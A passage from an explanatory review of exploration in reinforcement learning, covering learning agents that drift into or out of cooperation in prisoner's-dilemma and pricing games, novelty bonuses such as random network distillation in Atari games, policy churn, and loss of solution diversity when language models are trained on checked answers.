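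Two more predictions failed in Xu and Zhao's simulations. In theory, γ does not affect the rate of cooperation, but lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 reduced cooperation substantially for g up to 1.6. A smaller step size α should also bring the agents closer to the theory, but when Xu and Zhao lowered α from 0.05 to 0.005, with ε at 0.00001, cooperation emerged only from about g = 1.8.

They trace the mismatch to the smooth approximation, which replaces each update with its average, so two agents that start out identical stay identical. In a real run, Alice explores in one round and Bob in another, and their estimates drift apart. Once the difference is large enough, the pair can fall into mutual defection, which is hard to leave.

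Xu and Zhao also prove that, with a fixed step size, the long-run share of rounds in which both agents defect in this game approaches 100% as ε approaches zero. Without any exploration, the two agents always settle permanently on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

This is because agents can leave mutual cooperation through exploratory moves made one at a time. Each lone defection earns a high payoff and raises the agent's estimate of defection's value, until the agent switches. Leaving settled mutual defection takes at least two exploratory moves at once, because an agent that tries cooperation alone gets a low payoff. At ε = 0.00001, at least one agent departs from its preferred move about once in 100,000 rounds, but both do so in the same round only about once in 40 billion.

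By this account, the bias toward cooperation is temporary, but it can last an extremely long time. In simulations with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agents reached mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where defecting on a cooperator raises the payoff only from 3.74 to 3.87. The time this took rose sharply with g. In a pricing game with 100 prices, the corresponding time grew faster than exponentially as γ increased.

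Exploration causes part of the delay, because the target in every Q-learning update includes the agent's best current estimate. Suppose mutual cooperation at g = 1.8 has brought the best estimate to 360, equivalent to 3.6 per round at γ = 0.99. A trial that pays only 1.8 then has a target of 1.8 + 0.99 × 360 = 358.2, just 1.8 below the best estimate. Trying a poor option can therefore push its estimate back up and undo an earlier correction. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one of their pricing agents from exploring unprofitable prices, the agents reached the competitive price much sooner.

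Their proof also covers agents that explore some moves more often than others by a fixed factor, so an exploration weight of 3 on cooperation would change how long the agents take, but not which outcome survives as ε approaches zero.

The proof does not cover Boltzmann exploration, which economists call logit exploration. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, studies what agents without memory learn as they stop experimenting, and derives a formula relating the outcome to the step size and the payoffs. Agents using epsilon-greedy exploration end up only in mutual defection, while those using logit exploration can end up in mutual cooperation for some payoffs and step sizes.

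Unlike an epsilon-greedy agent, a Boltzmann agent rarely tries a move with a very low estimate. At a temperature of 0.1, it picks a move whose estimate is 1 lower than the other's only about 0.005% of the time. If two agents cooperate and both rate defection far lower, they will almost never try it. The unlucky Boltzmann agent with two options got stuck in the same way, but here getting stuck benefits both players.

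### Constant, decaying and absent randomness

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) asks the same question about bandit agents, which rate each move by the average of all its past payoffs and do not look ahead. These agents have no representation of the game or the other player. The researchers scale the payoffs so that a lone defector gets 1, a lone cooperator gets 0, mutual cooperation gives each player R, and mutual defection gives each a smaller payoff, P. On this scale, Banchio and Mantegazza's game with g = 1.8 has R = 0.9 and P = 0.1.

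Let m_C be the share of an agent's cooperative moves that its partner matched, and m_D the same share for defections. The agent's average payoff is R × m_C for cooperating and 1 − (1 − P) × m_D for defecting, so cooperation looks better when

R × m_C + (1 − P) × m_D > 1

With R = 0.9 and P = 0.1, the condition holds if the partner matches 56% of each kind of move. Two agents that chose by tossing separate coins would match about 50%. If the two agents' moves are uncorrelated, the condition fails whatever the payoffs.

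Douglas and colleagues say that agents have learned to collude if, from some round onwards, both always rate cooperation higher. Epsilon-greedy agents with a constant ε never do so in the long run, however small ε is. The same holds for other rules that keep a minimum probability on every move, provided that both agents' behaviour eventually settles down. (Douglas and colleagues construct an exception in which it does not.)

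This seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose agents also explored at a constant rate. The likely explanation is the size of the updates. When an agent averages all its payoffs from a move, each new payoff shifts the average less the more often the agent has made that move. An agent that has cooperated 950 times and defected 50 times adjusts its estimate for defection 19 times as strongly per try, which makes up for defecting one-nineteenth as often. Both estimates then adapt at the same pace, and Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem rules out lasting cooperation under that condition.

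When ε decays instead, the agents sometimes collude. Douglas and colleagues started ε at 1 and multiplied it by a constant η each round. They tested many combinations of R and P at three decay rates, running 30 trials of 10,000 rounds for each combination. With slow decay, collusion was likely when P was less than about a quarter of R and unlikely when P was higher.

The figure of a quarter comes from the early rounds. At first both agents move at random, and defection has the higher average payoff. As ε falls, both come to defect most of the time and cooperate only when they explore. Averaged over the whole decay, the partner matches about a quarter of these cooperative moves, so cooperation has an average payoff of about R/4. Mutual defection pulls the average for defection down towards P. If P is below R/4, the average for cooperation eventually becomes the higher of the two. By then the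 agents explore so little that they mostly collude by cooperating together, which raises cooperation's average further.

More exploration does not prevent this. An agent makes about 100 exploratory choices in total with η = 0.99, and about 1,000 with η = 0.999. In Douglas and colleagues' approximation, if P is 20% of R, the chance of collusion rises from about 80% with η = 0.99 to over 99% with η = 0.999. If P is 30% of R, it falls from about 21% to under 1%. Longer exploration reduces the role of luck, so the agents more reliably reach whichever outcome the payoffs favour.

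The result is different when agents explore at random for a set number of rounds and then commit to the move with the higher average payoff. Because they never settle into defecting together while they are still collecting data, their moves stay uncorrelated, and the chance of collusion falls exponentially as the exploration phase gets longer. The chance is 25% with a single round of exploration. For longer phases with R = 0.9 and P = 0.1, the paper's approximation of it roughly halves with every extra 100 rounds. The number of exploratory choices is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome unless we also know what the agents do between them.

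Agents with no randomness always collude if they follow identical rules. Two such agents with the same history make the same move every time, so they only receive R or P, and R is larger. This is the extreme case of the matched exploration that kept prices high for Bichler and colleagues' UCB sellers. Douglas and colleagues prove that UCB agents still collude if they break ties at random and their exploration setting lies within a certain range.

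Collusion is less common when the agents differ, but it still occurs. When Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB agents different exploration settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games ended in collusion. When the settings matched but one agent started up to 99 rounds earlier, 38% of 71,000 games did. In a separate pricing simulation, identical UCB agents charged the highest available price when demand was predictable and generally much lower prices when it was noisy.

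### When owners choose the exploration rate

In the studies described so far, the researchers fixed the exploration settings. A firm that uses a learning agent can choose them, and one might expect it to choose settings that let it undercut its rival. Conjeaud (2026) models this choice as a two-stage game in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*. First, two owners each pick a constant ε for a Q-learning agent without memory. The agents then play infinitely many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game, such as an auction or a pricing contest. Owners care only about their long-run average payoff, and the agents' starting estimates are random, as if left over from an earlier period of exploration.

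An equilibrium here is a pair of exploration rates that neither owner would want to change alone. Conjeaud proves that in every such equilibrium both owners earn more than the one-shot equilibrium payoff, which is 2 in Banchio and Mantegazza's version. The proof depends on what happens when an owner chooses ε = 0.

Suppose Alice's owner sets ε = 0 while Bob's owner chooses ε = 0.1. Sooner or later, Bob's agent defects for long enough that Alice's agent stops cooperating permanently. Bob's agent then learns to defect too, but it still cooperates by chance in 5% of rounds. With g = 1.8, Alice's owner earns 2.09 per round and Bob's owner earns 1.99. Any owner whose rival explores can therefore earn more than 2 by switching to ε = 0, so no pair of rates that gives an owner 2 or less can be an equilibrium.

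If both owners choose zero exploration, each earns at least 2. For some starting estimates the agents cooperate forever, so the expected payoff is above 2. Neither owner gains by exploring alone, so this pair of choices is an equilibrium. This is consistent with Xu and Zhao's theorem, because agents that never explore can stay in mutual cooperation, while agents that explore very rarely eventually leave it.

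In simulations with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, Conjeaud also found equilibria in which both owners have their agents explore, at higher rates than would maximise the owners' combined payoff. An agent with a higher ε than its partner discovers sooner that defection yields a higher payoff. It then defects while the partner is still cooperating, and these phases become longer and more frequent as the gap between their ε values grows. Each owner therefore has a reason to raise ε, even though this shortens the phases of mutual cooperation. This incentive is limited, because too high a rate ends mutual cooperation altogether.

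For g = 1.8 and two players, the equilibrium value of ε averaged about 0.08. With more players, each owner's extra exploration reduces overall cooperation less, and equilibrium payoffs fell closer to the one-shot level. Conjeaud detected no coupling between two agents when g was below 1.4. This also suggests that Banchio and Mantegazza's theory predicts cooperation over too wide a range, although the detection method may have missed some cases.

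### Adding a bias towards cooperation

Compte gives owners a different hyperparameter, a bias b that changes the greedy choice itself. The agent cooperates whenever

Q(cooperate) + b > Q(defect)

This bias affects every greedy choice, whereas an exploration weight matters only when the agent explores. The bias stays the same size however accurate the estimates become. With b = 0.04, the agent prefers cooperation even if it rates defection up to 0.04 higher.

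In Compte's main example, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 2.5 and a lone cooperator loses 0.5. Both agents start with estimates of 1 for defection and 0.95 for cooperation, on the same scale as the payoffs, and keep ε at 0.1 and α at 0.5. Compte ran 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds for each pair of biases.

| First agent's bias | Second agent's bias | Rounds of mutual cooperation | First owner's average payoff | Second owner's average payoff |
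|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 74% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 81% | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 87% | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 19% | 0.50 | 1.89 |

If only one owner adds a bias of 0.04, that owner earns more than without it, though the rival gains even more. There are two equilibria: both owners add 0.04, or both add 0.06. Both would earn more if each added 0.08, but either could then earn slightly more by removing the bias and exploiting the other agent. The other owner's payoff would drop to 0.50.

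A small bias helps because unbiased agents spend 73% of rounds in mutual defection. They leave it only if both happen to try cooperation at the same time, often enough to raise both agents' estimates of cooperation's value. Raising ε makes this more likely but also disrupts cooperation once it has begun. With α = 0.5, the chance of leaving mutual defection within 10,000 rounds rises from 4% at ε = 0.025 to 92% at ε = 0.1 and 100% at ε = 0.2, but the average payoff peaks at 1.18 around ε = 0.075 and falls to 1.07 at ε = 0.2. A bias makes the agents return to cooperation sooner after a disruption, before their estimates fall far enough to trap them in defection.

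Compte assumes that owners use trial and error to find the best bias on a short list. The results also depend on the step size, the payoffs and the number of rounds. With a smaller step size, agents may stay in whichever phase they started in, which gives owners less reason to add a bias. If a lone cooperator gains 0.5 instead of losing 0.5, mutual defection is easier to leave. With that payoff, owners still benefit from a bias over 10,000 rounds, but over 100,000 rounds the only equilibrium is for neither owner to add one.

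## Novelty bonuses in video games: when the weight on exploration changes the goal

Compte's bias changed which move an agent chose, but the agent still learned its values from the real payoffs. A novelty bonus goes into the reward itself, so it changes the values too. The agent trains on

r + c × b

where r is the task's own reward (in a video game, the points), b is a bonus for reaching something unfamiliar, and c is the weight on the bonus. Value estimates add up future rewards, so they now include future novelty. The agent can therefore learn a long route whose only attraction is an unexplored room at the end, which an epsilon-greedy agent would have to find by chance.

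### Why Montezuma's Revenge called for a bonus

The best-known test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent moving at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

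The simplest bonus is 1/√N(s), where N(s) counts visits to state s. A first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. But a game rarely shows exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count would stay at 1. Pseudo-counts solve this with a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If ρ is the probability before the model trains on a screen once more and ρ′ is the probability afterwards, the pseudo-count is

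N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once raises its estimated probability from 1% to 1.1%, its pseudo-count is about 10. Seeing a screen also raises the probability of similar screens, so a new view of a familiar room gets a high count and a small bonus.

Other bonuses measure prediction error, which tends to be high where the agent has little experience. Random network distillation (RND), the method Burda and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

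1. Before training, the designer creates a neural network with random weights and never changes it. This target network turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning.
2. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output for the screens the agent encounters.
3. At each step, the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs for the new screen.
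4. The program divides the bonus by a running measure of how much total bonuses vary, which keeps its scale similar across games.
5. The agent estimates future points and future bonuses separately, adds them together and updates its policy. The predictor then trains on some of the same screens, which lowers their bonus next time.

Burda and colleagues gave points a weight of 2 and the bonus a weight of 1, so c = 0.5. Their agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for a similar agent without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. Agents trained on the bonus alone still found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

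### How the weight reverses a preference

Suppose an agent can either finish a task for a single reward of 1 or spend 100 steps beside a source of endless random noise that yields a novelty bonus of 0.2 per step. If the bonus is multiplied by a weight c, the noise yields 100 × 0.2 × c = 20c in total, so the agent prefers it once c exceeds 0.05. Raising c from 0.04 to 0.06 increases that total from 0.8 to 1.2, which is enough to switch the agent's preference from the task to the noise.

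More training does not help, because the agent has correctly learned that noise is worth more under the reward it was given.

The threshold also depends on when the agent receives the task reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 100 bonuses are worth 12.7c instead of 20c. If the task reward comes immediately, the threshold rises to 0.079. If it comes only on the last of the 100 steps, the threshold falls to 0.029. A bonus therefore outweighs a distant reward more easily, even though distant rewards are the usual reason for adding a bonus.

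A bonus that fades biases the agent only temporarily. Suppose the source yields 0.2/√n on the agent's n-th step beside it, and each episode still lasts 100 steps. With c = 1, each of the first four episodes beside the source is worth more than the task, but the fifth is worth less, at 0.94. In general, the source stays more attractive than the task for roughly 4c² episodes, so with c = 5 the bias lasts about 100 episodes. This assumes that the agent's estimates keep up with the falling bonus, but in practice they lag behind.

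### The noisy television

In 1991, soon after proposing prediction error as a reward, Jürgen Schmidhuber described how agents rewarded this way are drawn to noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts his remedy, which was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. An agent would then earn nothing from noise, because noise never becomes more predictable. Burda and colleagues point out that rewards of this kind tend to need a lot of computation.

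The thought experiment usually features a television that shows random images. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested the idea in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from its start and nothing elsewhere. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, while those given a bonus for failing to predict the result of their own actions usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

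RND avoids this problem by training the predictor to match the output of a target network. The next image on a television may be impossible to guess, but the target network always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor can in principle learn that output.

When the researchers replaced the RND bonus in Montezuma's Revenge with one for failing to predict the next screen, the average score was only 400, far below that of the agent with no bonus. The researchers had programmed the game to repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it through. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, collecting a bonus that never ran out.

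Once RND agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments remain novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

The same bonus was too weak elsewhere in the game. To finish the first level, the agent must save two of its four keys for a pair of doors at the end and give up the points for opening easier doors earlier. The bonus for saving keys did not make up for those points, so agents rarely discovered the strategy. A single weight can therefore be too high in one part of a game and too low in another.

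### Do bonuses tuned on one game help in others?

Researchers often chose their bonus settings on Montezuma's Revenge. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues did the same in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), then ran the agents on 60 Atari games. They trained every agent with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, for 200 million frames and averaged the results over five runs. The agents with bonuses also explored with epsilon-greedy, so the comparison isolates what the bonus added. They also tested noisy networks, which explore through random noise in the network's weights and leave the reward unchanged.

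| Game | Epsilon-greedy only | With RND | With pseudo-counts | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 4,340 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 20,898 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 9,556 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 9,719 |

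The bonuses helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, but across the full set of games, losses in some roughly offset gains in others. Agents scored higher without them even in Gravitar and Private Eye, which researchers class as hard to explore. In Chopper Command, where exploration is easy, RND cut the score by almost 80%. Noisy networks gave the most consistent improvement overall.

The benefit of a bonus also depends on the agent that receives it. In Private Eye, Burda and colleagues' agent scored 105 without a bonus and 8,666 with RND, but Rainbow scored 26,039 with epsilon-greedy alone. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already get some of the same benefit without a bonus, because it replays rare but informative experiences more often.

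They also tested whether the choice of tuning game had caused the poor results by retuning RND and pseudo-counts on five other games, most of them easier. Scores improved on those five games, but neither method did better on other easy games. The best weight for pseudo-counts fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, while the best weight for RND stayed at 0.00005. Both retuned values were the lowest in their search ranges, so an even smaller bonus might have worked better. Training for a billion frames did not solve the problem either. In the hard games, the extra data clearly helped only RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

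The bonuses often lowered scores, but these results don't show why in each game. An agent might have learned to prefer novelty to points, or the shifting bonus might have made the points harder to learn. The value of c doesn't show which happened. RND's weight was 0.5 in Burda and colleagues' experiments and 0.00005 here, probably because the programs scaled their rewards differently.

*β-DQN* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in its comparison of exploration methods on small games. In six mazes with rare rewards, adding RND to a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, raised the average success rate from 49% to 82%. In five miniature Atari games with frequent rewards, adding RND lowered the average score from 36.4 to 22.8.

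### What happens when the bonus is switched off

Setting c to 0 removes the bonus from future rewards, but the agent's estimates still contain the bonuses it has already received. In a one-step problem with a step size of 0.1, each further try of an action removes a tenth of the leftover bonus from that action's estimate, so removing 90% takes 22 tries.

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, avoid the mixture by learning two sets of values. Q covers only task rewards and U covers only exploration rewards. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest

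Q(s,a) + κ U(s,a)

where κ is the weight on exploration. Setting κ to 0 leaves an agent that acts on task values alone, with nothing to unlearn.

The experiment compared this method with the usual combined reward in a simulated taxi task on a five-by-five grid. The task reward was 1 for delivering the passenger and −0.1 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. The exploration reward was 0 for the first try of an action in a given state and −1 for every repeat. Exploration stopped once an agent had scored above 0.1 in five consecutive tests.

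| Method | Average episodes to reach the target | Average score after exploration stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Separate values | 111 | 0.08 |
| Combined reward | 242 | −33.26 |

A score of −33 amounts to more than 300 wrong pick-ups or drop-offs. The agent probably made these errors because the combined estimates still favoured whatever it had tried least, including useless actions. Agents with epsilon-greedy exploration and no bonus never reached the target.

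Performance also collapsed on a version of the cliff grid when Morere and Ramos stopped exploration in the combined-reward agents after 30 episodes. They froze learning then too, which makes the test severe because further training could have removed some of the old bonus. When they turned exploration back on in another run, both kinds of agent improved at similar rates. The collapse therefore comes from stopping while the estimates still mix reward and bonus, and does not mean that such agents can never learn the task.

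Burda and colleagues' RND agent estimates future game reward and future novelty bonuses separately, but it trains a single policy on both combined. Ignoring the novelty estimate after training therefore doesn't remove the policy's learned tendency to seek novelty.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Some bonuses cannot change which policy is best, however large their weight. The classic form, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays

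F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. Over an episode, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against what it loses on leaving. Only the first and last potentials remain. If the last is zero, the discounted total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and this total is the same whatever the agent does. The bonus can guide learning along the way but can't make one route better than another.

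*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that novelty bonuses may not have this form. They depend on the agent's history and on networks that keep changing, not just on the current state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to cover such bonuses and gives a way to convert them to this form. The basic idea, as described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), is to let the bonuses build up during an episode and subtract them all at the last step. In the earlier example, an agent that collects 20c from the noise loses 20c at the end, so earning the task reward of 1 is the better choice at any weight.

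Forbes and colleagues tested the conversion in a maze with a locked door and on a cliff grid. They found that it kept agents from settling on an inferior policy and could speed up training. The guarantee holds only if episodes end and the bonuses do not depend on the agent's later actions. It also concerns only which policy is best, so an agent may still fail to find that policy in a limited run.

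*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) trains two policies, one on task reward plus a novelty bonus and the other on task reward alone. The first may pursue novelty only if it earns as much task reward as the second. The algorithm enforces this condition with a multiplier that it adjusts during training, so the designer does not have to guess one weight for the whole run.

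An ordinary bonus can also end up harmless if it fades. For the final policy to match the one the task reward alone would favour, the bonus must shrink to zero in every state the agent keeps visiting, and the agent must then keep learning long enough to clear old bonuses from its value estimates. It must also have found the better options by then, or keep exploring in some other way. Even then, the bonus may determine which of several equally good policies the agent keeps.

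Count bonuses meet the first condition, but prediction errors caused by noise do not. RND's bonus shrinks, but dividing it by a running measure of its own size can slow the decline. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies RND by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution, which allows analysis of how the bonus converges. The analysis assumes that these distributions are independent across states, which may not hold when a neural network produces them.

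### When epsilon is not the real exploration rate

Removing the bonus and setting ε to 0 does not necessarily stop exploration, because the greedy action can keep changing as the agent learns. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that a single update to a deep Q-network learning Atari games changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. Before this, the researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the deep Q-network, how many updates a change of that size would take. The median guess was 1,000.

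Each update to a neural network shifts the estimated values of actions in many states, often by enough to swap the top two actions. These swaps continued even after performance had levelled off, so many of them were not improvements. They still gave the agent varied experience, because it kept acting on slightly different policies.

Schaul and colleagues tested how much this mattered on 15 games. In one version they set ε to 0 after the first 2% of training, and the agents often learned as well as with the usual 0.01. In another they kept ε but made the agent act on an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. This removed most of the churn and sometimes hurt performance. When they removed both sources of exploration, performance collapsed in most games.

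An experimenter who changed only ε might therefore wrongly conclude that these agents hardly need to explore. Exploration weights also have a limited effect here, because at ε = 0.01 a weight of 3 on one action affects only the 1% of steps where the agent chooses at random, and churn continues regardless. Churn also probably favours actions whose estimates are close to the best, so it may not help an agent that badly underrates a good option.

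### Exploration that adjusts itself

More recent methods adjust how much the agent explores based on its results. Zhang and colleagues' β-DQN learns a function β that estimates how often the agent has taken each action in each state. It uses this function and the value estimates to build a set of policies. Some try rarely used actions, some test actions whose estimated values may be too high, and one sticks to well-tested actions. Before each episode, a controller adds each policy's recent average score to a bonus for its share of exploratory actions, and picks the policy with the highest total.

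This bonus affects which data the agent collects but isn't added to the rewards it learns values from. Its size can still be wrong for a game, because the share lies between 0 and 1, which is large compared with a maze score of at most 1 but tiny compared with a Space Invaders score near 100. Even so, with the same group of settings for all games, β-DQN averaged an 83% success rate in the mazes and a score of 52.4 in the miniature Atari games, compared with 49% and 36.4 for the ordinary deep Q-network. β-DQN needed 39% more computation.

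Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, tie exploration directly to performance in robot control. They point out that the weight on an entropy bonus has to fall to zero by the end of training, and that a good schedule for this is hard to find. Their method instead sets a minimum amount of randomness. For continuous actions, the spread of the agent's choices must be at least

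σ₀ (1 − g)

where σ₀ is the starting minimum and g is the agent's current score as a share of the best possible score. An agent at 20% of the maximum must keep 80% of the starting minimum, however long it has trained. If it gets stuck on a poor policy, its exploration therefore stays high, whereas a schedule based on time would keep lowering it.

Yan and colleagues report that their method made learning more efficient and stable across a range of simulated robot tasks. The method needs the best possible score, and when that is unknown, they estimate it from the best results so far. This could be risky if the agent has found only a mediocre policy, because that policy would look nearly perfect and exploration would fall too soon. In their experiments, however, they found the method robust when the maximum was unknown. They designed it for tasks with frequent rewards, so it does not replace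 novelty bonuses in games like Montezuma's Revenge.

No method is yet best across all these tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that epsilon-greedy and entropy bonuses remain the most common choices, partly because more elaborate methods need careful tuning. Systems that run many agents with different exploration settings have beaten the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set, but they needed billions of frames. Novelty bonuses can still help when rewards are very rare. In the hardest of Zhang and colleagues' mazes, RND succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 16% for β-DQN and 0% for the ordinary deep Q-network.

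## Language models trained on checked answers: how one correct method crowds out others

Developers rarely give a language model a novelty bonus when a program can check its answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers use this mainly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The reward does not depend on how the model reached the answer, so two correct methods earn the same reward, but training still tends to make one crowd out the other.

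### How group-relative training works

A widely used form of RLVR, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. It builds each one by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) at random from its own probabilities.
2. The checker scores each answer 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
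4. An update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but a variant called Dr. GRPO skips this step. Another rule, MaxRL, divides by the average reward instead, which gives +3 and −1 here and gives rare successes more weight. Under all three rules, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because the rewards don't differ.

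A language model explores by sampling its own answers. There is no ε setting to give every method an equal chance, and a method that the model uses once in 1,000 answers will be missing from 98% of groups of 16. The model's preferences from earlier training therefore act as exploration weights. The weight of 3 in the first section stayed fixed, but these weights change with every update, because reinforcing an answer makes the model more likely to use its method again.

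### A worked step

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.3 and by method B with probability 0.2, and gets it wrong with probability 0.5. It has a softmax policy, which applies the Boltzmann formula to preference scores instead of value estimates. Its expected reward is 0.5. The average policy-gradient update changes the score of each option by

step size × probability of the option × (reward of the option − expected reward)

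With a step size of 1, this gives:

| Option | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.300 | +0.15 | 0.363 |
| Method B | 0.200 | +0.10 | 0.230 |
| Wrong answer | 0.500 | −0.25 | 0.406 |

Both correct methods become more likely, but the ratio of their probabilities grows from 1.50 to about 1.58. Method A gains more only because the model samples it more often, so training reinforces it more often.

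If the model keeps making this average update in small steps, the split between the two methods depends only on the accuracy it has reached:

| Accuracy | Correct answers that use A | Correct answers that use B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 69% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% |

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, prove that Dr. GRPO and MaxRL follow the same average path at different speeds. In this idealised model, the method with the initial lead eventually takes all the probability. The reward itself doesn't favour that outcome, since any split between A and B earns the same once accuracy reaches 100%. The pull also weakens as accuracy rises, which is why B still supplies one correct answer in six at 99%.

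Sampling noise adds to this. In an actual group, a Dr. GRPO update with a step size of 1 changes the logarithm of the ratio between A and B by

(1 − average reward of the group) × (number of A answers − number of B answers) / group size

A group of eight with three A answers, no B answers and five wrong ones raises the A-to-B ratio from 1.50 to 1.90 in one update. About 17% of groups of eight contain no B answer. Other groups happen to contain more B than A and lower the ratio, but the average update amplifies whatever lead chance has produced. Two methods that start equally likely would stay equally likely under the average update, but in real runs their probabilities would drift apart, and different seeds could favour different methods.

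A method that has become rare is unlikely to recover. If the model uses it with a probability of 1%, it is missing from 85% of groups of 16 answers. The unlucky bandit agent got stuck for a similar reason, but it had abandoned the better option, whereas B is as good as A.

### Counting correct methods

To test whether real models narrow in this way, researchers need a checker that recognises the method as well as the answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues built one for a set of problems called ModeBench. It has five kinds of task:

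- colouring a network of points so that no two connected points share a colour
- combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown)
- writing a one-line Python function that returns a divisor for each of four numbers
- choosing the steps that solve an equation
- picking ingredients that meet nutritional limits

In Countdown, for example, 3, 6 and 9 can make 18 as 3 + 6 + 9 or 6 × 9 ÷ 3. The checker counts these as two solution modes but treats 9 × 6 ÷ 3 as a repeat of the second. At the easiest level, each kind of task has 384 training and 128 test problems. The average number of known modes per problem ranges from about 5 in Countdown to 229 in Python.

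Their measure of diversity is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different modes:

1 − Σ q²

where q is the share of correct answers that use each mode. For methods A and B at 60% and 40%, the result is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. At 83% and 17% it is 0.28, and a model that always uses one mode scores 0. A simple count of different correct answers would rise whenever a model became more accurate, because it would have more correct answers to count. This measure avoids that problem.

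d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on each kind of task under GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, with five seeds each. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

Neither longer training nor larger groups restored the variety. In a smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter model, average diversity was 0.004 after the usual eight passes through the training problems and 0.013 after twelve. Raising the group size from 16 to 24 gave 0.008. In Python, only 1.5% of this model's groups mixed right and wrong answers, so it had almost nothing to learn from. In each of the five runs, the model ended up giving the same answer every time it was given a particular problem.

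This narrowing is much greater than in the two-method calculation above, which leaves out sampling noise and treats each problem separately. In a real network, an update on one problem also changes the answers to others.

Seven hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also gave narrow ranges of answers. On average, their answers were as diverse as those of a model that divides its correct answers evenly among 1.2 to 1.5 modes. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 of its answers to one set of colouring problems right, but 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. With 512 attempts at each Python problem, it found on average between one and four of more than 200 modes.

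These results do not show that RLVR narrowed the hosted models, because d'Aliberti and colleagues could not compare them with earlier versions. In at least one task, the narrowness was partly due to the wording of the problems, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 used more modes when the researchers removed a hint from the equation problems.

### Replaying stored solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is to stop relying on the model to rediscover a method. When a new mode first appears in training, the program stores one example of it, up to 16 per problem. Each later update also raises the probability of all the stored examples for one problem, giving them equal weight however often the model found them.

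If the program has stored one example each of methods A and B, replay changes B's score in proportion to
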